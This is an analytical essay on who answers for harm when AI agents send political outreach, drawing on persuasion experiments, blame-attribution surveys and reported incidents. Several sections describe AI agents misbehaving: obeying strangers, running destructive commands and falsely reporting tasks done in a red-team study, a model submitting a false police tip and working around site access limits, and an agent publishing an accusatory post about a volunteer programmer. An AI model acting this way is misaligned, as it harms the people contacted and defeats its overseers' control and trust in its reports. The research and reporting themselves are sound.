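Users of language models know that the models sometimes get things wrong, but a vendor that adjusts a model to win over more voters should also know that such adjustments have tended to increase the share of false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues released these results in July 2025, more than a year before the midterms. Science later published them alongside a commentary, Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, with a warning of "an extensive threat of misinformation" in its summary. A company that sold persuasive agents to campaigns in 2026 would have trouble claiming that it had not been warned.

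A vendor also can't make its agent more persuasive without recording conversations and measuring their effects. It could check the same records for accuracy, so if it measures persuasion but never checks accuracy, it has chosen not to know about the agent's false claims.

Campaigns are less likely to know. Their staff probably don't read Science, and they can reasonably rely on a vendor's expertise up to a point. But a campaign that asks for a more persuasive agent can also ask how the change affected the agent's accuracy, and if the vendor can't answer, the campaign has been warned that the agent may be inaccurate.

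All this evidence comes from controlled experiments, which differ from field outreach. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they say it is unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political conversation with an AI outside a survey. The people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In Wisconsin, only about 0.9% of the people Defend Our Courts texted replied. Even if all of those who replied had moved by 9.4 points, the average shift among everyone texted would have been less than a tenth of a point.

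The accuracy results probably carry over better, since they concern what a model writes and not how long a voter will listen. Even so, the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and campaigns in late 2026 could rent much stronger ones. The experiments also didn't test models restricted to approved documents, as Convos' agents are supposed to be. Both differences should reduce errors, though only the vendors have the records to show by how much.

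The experiments are also stronger evidence against some vendors than others. A vendor whose agent misstates a rival's voting record while arguing for its client had a published warning about almost exactly that error. The agent in the polling-hours case was trying to raise turnout and wasn't arguing with anybody. The experiments don't show that pushing a model to get supporters to the polls makes it worse at giving the closing time, so the case against that agent's vendor has to depend on the more general knowledge that models invent facts.

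### Six agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do when they have email accounts, a memory and control of a computer. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source program that Kloiber used for his letters. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. Each agent had an owner who configured it and could change its permissions, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to make them fail.

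The paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. Some could not reliably tell their owner from an impostor. Agents also passed unsafe practices and damaging claims about people to one another. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

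Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Suppose a voter asks a campaign's agent to stop texting her, and it replies that it has removed her number but leaves it on the list. A manager who reviews only the agent's messages may miss the failure, because finding it requires checking the list itself.

The agents' openness to strangers is also a concern, because a campaign's outreach agent hears from thousands of people, nearly all of them outsiders with no right to give it orders. *Agents of Chaos* adds credibility to Nathan Rifkin's worry that hostile users could manipulate a campaign's chatbot, although the laboratory agents had far more tools than a texting product needs.

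The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example of each. They also report attempts that didn't work, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing, the email equivalent of what Steve Kramer did with Kathy Sullivan's phone number.

Surprisingly, the agents showed little initiative. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this. So in February 2026, a level-four outreach agent built on this software might have needed a lot of prodding. The agents were also poor at recognising when a task was beyond them. Products such as IONCandidate must be able to do this to pass difficult conversations to staff at the right moment.

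Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the failures. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, not agents, and note that the owner and the model's supplier both shape how an agent behaves. They call accountability and delegated authority unresolved questions and ask lawyers and policymakers to take them up urgently. Calling them unresolved is fair when a stranger tricks someone else's agent, since the stranger, the owner and the developer may all have contributed. It is harder to justify when a deployer knows about these failures and gives a similar agent the same powers without extra safeguards.

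### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The laboratory agents dealt mostly with researchers who had agreed to take part. In three other cases, agents contacted outsiders without their consent. None involved a campaign's agent, but they give some idea of how long it takes for a person to take responsibility for an unwanted message.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in and submitted the form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on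 US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out about the bogus tip on 28 September, and Fortune reports that the company called the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because the website had automatically marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

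Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and similar episodes. Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company said it was changing its training, and it cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

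Once Anthropic had found the tip, nobody disputed who was responsible for it, because the company was both the developer and the deployer. Nobody there could have predicted a false murder tip in Philadelphia. But a company that lets a model invent tasks and perform them on random live websites can expect it to find forms on some of them, and some of what it submits to reach people who will take it seriously. The committee in the polling-hours case did something similar when it gave its agent a broad goal and real recipients, with nobody watching the agent.

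In political outreach, a persistent agent might treat a voter's blocking its number as an obstacle and try her by email or from another line. Once the report came out in October 2026, a campaign could reasonably expect a vendor to have tested for this, though the election was only 25 days away.

The 72 days also suggest that a developer can be expected to catch very little. Anthropic was running this test itself and could see everything the model did. The developer in the polling-hours case had much less information, so it would be unrealistic to expect it to spot a wrong closing time overnight.

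### An attack on a volunteer programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected it. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, in which the agent complained that Shambaugh had rejected the code because AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

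Shambaugh did not initially know who was running the agent. The operator came forward in mid-February, within about a week, but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. He said he had not commissioned the post or read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

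If his account is true, this real incident closely resembles the case of the volunteer and the polling hours. One person set up OpenClaw, and the agent published something about a real individual that no human had read beforehand. But the only evidence for what the operator knew is his own word, and he had an obvious reason to distance himself from the post. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had pretended to be AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant only for agents.

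Even if it is true, his excuse is weak. He ran the agent to find out what it would do without supervision, so he can hardly complain that it surprised him. The volunteer, by contrast, only wanted her agent to remind people to vote.

Shambaugh got an explanation and an apology, but without the operator's name he couldn't check the explanation or sue. The operator had also rotated between several AI models, which would have made it harder for any one developer to see what the agent was doing. The technology site Ars Technica later published a story about the affair that contained quotations made up by an AI, then withdrew the story. In that case, readers knew which publisher was responsible for the false quotations.

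### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment by a nonprofit called Sage. Several AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals that Sage sets. During two weeks in the autumn of 2025, the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Sage found that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. Many never reached anyone because the agents had invented the addresses.

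On Christmas Day 2025 the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. One of them emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Nobody at Sage had chosen Pike or asked the agents to write to strangers. Pike was furious and said so in public. Within about a day, Adam Binksmith of Sage explained that the agents had only recently begun emailing many people, and said Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited messages.

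The email to Pike did no lasting harm, but it shows how a pleasant goal can lead an agent to contact people who would rather be left alone. The goal "Raise turnout among our supporters" is at least as likely to do this, because contacting people is the obvious way to achieve it. Sage had less excuse than the operator of a new system, since it had already seen its agents send hundreds of faulty emails. A vendor that lets its agent keep texting after a first batch of complaints would also have less excuse.

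### How soon somebody has to notice

How quickly someone answered for these messages depended largely on whether the recipient complained and whether anyone could tell who ran the agent. Pike complained immediately about a project whose operator was publicly known, and he got a response in about a day. Shambaugh complained just as promptly but had to wait for an anonymous man to come forward. The Philadelphia police never saw the tip, so they had not complained, and they did not hear about it for 81 days.

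In the polling-hours case, even a one-day response would have been too slow, because the agent sent its messages the day before the election. A voter who knew the correct time might have written back at once, but her reply would have gone to the agent, which could have apologised to her without correcting the other 4,999 messages. The committee and the vendor therefore couldn't reasonably rely on complaints. They had to prevent the error or find it in the log within hours.

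The incidents also make it harder for a volunteer to plead surprise when she asks her agent to remind three friends and it texts 5,000 strangers. A few years ago she could have done so honestly, but by November 2026 the press had reported on an agent that publicly attacked a programmer and another that sent the police a false murder tip. Anyone able to install OpenClaw had a fair chance of hearing about the attack on the programmer, Shambaugh, because that agent also used OpenClaw. She might still not have imagined 5,000 texts, but she had good reason to make the agent ask her before it contacted anyone she hadn't named.

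## Whom people blame when an AI sends the message

A voter who finds the polls closed will probably blame somebody long before a court does. No published study seems to have asked people whom they would blame for messages that an AI agent wrote and sent to voters by itself, but a few have asked similar questions about other harms. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 people in the UK and the US, using a story in which several hundred bank accounts are hacked, usually by an AI system.

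### Who chose the means

In one study, about 160 people read one of three versions of a story about an AI that hacks a bank. In the first, a user named Henry Brown orders the AI to make money by breaking into bank accounts. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he asks for nothing but mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. A later study repeated two of these versions and added a careless developer. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings don't have to add up to 100.

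| Version of the story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hack, developer was careless | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack, developer was careless | 36 | 68 | 82 |

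People blamed users much less when the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. The committee in the polling-hours case set a goal and left the rest to its agent, so it most resembles the user who asked for money. But the AI in the story chose to commit a crime, while the committee's agent made a mistake. People usually blame deliberate wrongs more than accidents, so they might blame the agent less than these numbers suggest.

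Adding the developer lowered the blame on Brown, the user, from 50 to 36, but only in the version where he hadn't ordered the hack. This is surprising, because that version also said he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The committee's main fault was failing to supervise, which the public may overlook when there is a careless company to blame.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Carro and Lagnado compared people recruited for separate studies, and the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Their analysis also didn't show that the user's blame fell by more than the AI's. And the developer was always at fault, having either skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure or released the system knowing it could help attack banks. A developer that had tested its model properly might get far less than 82.

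The user also got less blame when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where he asked only for money, his blame was 28 instead of 50, although the description added nothing about his own conduct. A campaign might likewise get less blame if it explained that its outreach agent is made up of several pieces of software.

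None of this shows that a committee gets less blame by using an AI agent than by using a volunteer. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI told Brown to generate money quickly and he chose to hack the bank. Brown's blame rating was 94 and the AI's was 26. People therefore judged a human more harshly than a machine in either role. But no version had one person instruct another, which is the comparison a campaign would need.

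### The cost of using AI at all

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment on political outreach in which nothing went wrong. In February and March 2026, the researchers surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign on the opposing side had contacted them about it. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and it either offered information or openly tried to change the person's mind. Varying these two factors independently let the researchers separate people's dislike of persuasion from their dislike of AI.

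They measured six outcomes on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points each outcome changed when the outreach was persuasive instead of informational, and when an AI replaced the human.

| Outcome | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (possibly chance) | −0.23 | +0.02 (possibly chance) | −0.03 (possibly chance) |
| Feeling that the outreach threatens one's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
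| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Persuasion mainly made people feel pressured, while the use of AI made the contact seem improper to them. People agreed more strongly that the contact was "not how campaigns should operate" when an AI made it, by 0.37 standard deviations in the US and 0.36 in the UK. Persuasion had a smaller effect on the same question, at 0.21 in the US and 0.28 in the UK.

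Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people most disliked outreach in which an AI tried to persuade them. But the effects of using an AI and of trying to persuade didn't reinforce each other, as the researchers had expected they would. In the UK, using an AI did less additional damage on four of the six outcomes when the outreach was persuasive. So automation may do the most damage when a message looks most helpful, such as a reminder to vote. But the committee in the polling-hours case was writing to its own supporters, who might be more forgiving than people who hear from the other side.

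Using an AI didn't make people less willing to take part, so a campaign that judges its agent by reply rates could miss the damage. The vendors' clients who prefer to stay anonymous may have sensed this damage. Participants in the experiment always knew when they were dealing with an AI, so a campaign that hides its agent would avoid the damage unless somebody found out. That gives the campaign a reason not to disclose it.

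People were asked whether organisations using the approach "should be publicly held accountable", which is close to asking who should answer for the outreach. The average answer was 4.8 out of 7 in the US and 5.1 in the UK. But these averages include people who had read about a human campaigner politely offering information, so they partly reflect a general suspicion of campaigns. The question also didn't mention vendors or developers, and no poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked whether a developer should be liable for a political message that an AI agent sent by itself.

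### Do voters punish the party?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) asked 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 ways of using AI, showing each person nine of them. About 64% of those who read about lifelike digital characters that talk to voters on their own thought this was not how campaigns should act. The figure was the same for robocalls in which an AI pretends to be the candidate or a volunteer, compared with 55% for writing emails and speeches and 48% for planning canvassers' routes. People seem to object to automated conversation even when deception isn't mentioned, although respondents weren't told whether the digital characters would identify themselves as AI.

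This disapproval did the parties very little harm. In June 2024 the same researchers ran an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read that candidates from one of the two parties had used AI deceptively. Democrats and Republicans who read this about their own party saw it as a breach of campaign norms but didn't rate the party any lower. Independents didn't rate the party any lower either.

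In the 2026 experiment, opinion of the organisation fell by half a point, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because the 2026 participants knew only the organisation's position on one issue and how it contacted people, whereas most Americans made up their minds about the Democrats and Republicans long ago. If so, a little-known group such as Defend Our Courts risks a bigger drop in public opinion than a national party does. Neither project tested a named candidate or measured how people voted.

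Some of the anger went to the technology instead. In another experiment, with 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues told one group that candidates of all parties were making fake AI videos of their opponents. Support for immediately halting the development and use of powerful AI was 38% in that group, compared with 29% among people who had read nothing. Blaming the technology may be reasonable. If every party does something objectionable, voters can't punish it by switching parties, and a ban may look like the only remedy left. But developers could then face stricter regulation because of what campaigns do with their models.

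### When jurors can't blame the machine

An AI agent can't pay damages or apologise, so it matters whom people blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, which included a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's files. They divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI's user, the company that supplied it and the AI itself.

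Of the 190 jurors who understood both of their cases, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one. Jurors who thought of AI systems as having minds weren't much more likely to do so. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that deleted the files and none to the company, reasoning that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The juror came up with this argument unaided, and California's AB 316 forbids defendants from making that kind of argument.

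Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Some gave the AI's share to the company. One wrote that the "creator should bear the burden" when nobody can hold the AI to account. But in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors gave at least part of its share to the victim or the user.

That figure overstates the problem because it includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion when the AI was removed. For example, one juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then 12%, 47% and 41% without the AI. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only departures from the original proportions, blame had shifted to the victim or user in 27% of the judgments. Another juror began with the same four numbers but ended with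 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so removing the AI had reduced the company's share.

A law like AB 316 therefore can't guarantee that the machine's share of the blame goes to the companies behind it. In the polling-hours case, the committee is the user, so blame that shifted to it would at least fall on someone who had been careless. It would be worse if the blame shifted to the voters, who could have looked up the closing time themselves. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing in an ordinary negligence case.

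Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any careless defendant who has money, except for any share that jurors blame on the victim. If voters had a valid claim and the committee had spent all its funds by election day, the vendor would have to pay the committee's share too.

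Jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by explaining different liability rules to the jurors and showing them what each division of fault would cost. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the threshold at which the amounts jumped, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. This is reassuring, but no real victim stood to be paid.

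The study also cites earlier work by Lima and colleagues, who found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. The public may therefore expect developers to pay more than American law currently requires. However, Lima and colleagues didn't ask about political messages, and a developer whose model is part of a vendor's texting product is further from the harm than one that sells a machine directly.

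### Blame without a gap

People in these experiments readily assigned blame when an autonomous machine did harm. When the user had asked only for money and the developer had been careless, Carro and Lagnado's participants put substantial blame on each of the user, the AI and the developer. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps might expect people instead to be unsure whom to blame, or to settle on a scapegoat, as Danaher feared.

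Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against the responsibility gap. It counts against the idea that people will stop holding humans responsible once machines act autonomously. But it doesn't refute Matthias, whose argument was about whom it is just to blame, which a survey can't settle. The Henry Brown who only mentioned his campaign funds asked for nothing, yet he got 49 points of blame for the hack, while the Brown who asked for quick money got 50. If people blame both men about equally, their ratings are a poor guide to what either deserves, and the first man looks rather like one of Danaher's scapegoats.

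The results fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. It predicts that blame will fall on the person closest to the machine, but when the story included a careless developer, Brown scored 36 and the developer scored 82. However, nobody had hired Brown to watch the AI, and none of these studies included an employee whose job was to approve its output.

The studies also didn't include a case in which everybody was careful, which is where a real gap is most plausible. To test that, researchers would need a story like the one in which 40 voters get the wrong closing time despite everyone's precautions. People might well blame the committee anyway. A campaign could learn from that result what to expect from angry voters, but it wouldn't show that the committee had done anything wrong.
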